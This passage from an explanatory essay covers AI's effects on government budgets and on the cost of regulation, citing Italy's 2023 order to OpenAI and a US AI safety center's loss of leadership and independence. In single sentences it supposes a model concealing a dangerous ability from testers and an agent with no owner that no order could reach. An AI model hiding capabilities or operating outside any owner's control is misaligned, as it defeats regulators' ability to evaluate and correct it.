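Faster growth could more than make up for lost wage taxes. AI improved the US budget in every scenario that Dynan and colleagues modeled. A government with rising revenue could spend more on regulators, and owning shares in AI companies would give it another source of income.

Borrowing can cover a temporary gap. After borrowing $105 billion a year for ten years at 4 percent, the United States would owe about $1.05 trillion more and pay an additional $42 billion a year in interest, before counting interest on the interest. It could afford that for a while. A poor country that lost the same share of its revenue would probably pay a higher rate, and might not find lenders at all, because lenders care about a government's ability to tax.

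AI can also make enforcement cheaper, as it already does for some tax authorities. A regulator could use it to read thousands of safety reports or test a model in many languages. But companies can use AI to prepare for the tests or contest the results, so cheaper enforcement won't necessarily make them easier to regulate.

Some of the most effective regulation costs very little. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, a small agency, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes to satisfy the regulator. The agency needed legal authority and a company that wanted Italian customers. It would have needed far more expertise to show that a model was concealing a dangerous ability. An order like the one OpenAI received would also have no effect on an agent with no owner to receive it.

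The American center's recent troubles also have little to do with tax revenue. Its funding held steady, but by November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Former government officials told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that officials at the center had also been asked to report informally to the White House. The story contrasts AI with cars, for which the government runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets safety standards. AI companies share details of their models with the center under voluntary agreements. With $100 million a year, the center could test many more models, but it would still have no power of its own to take one off the market.
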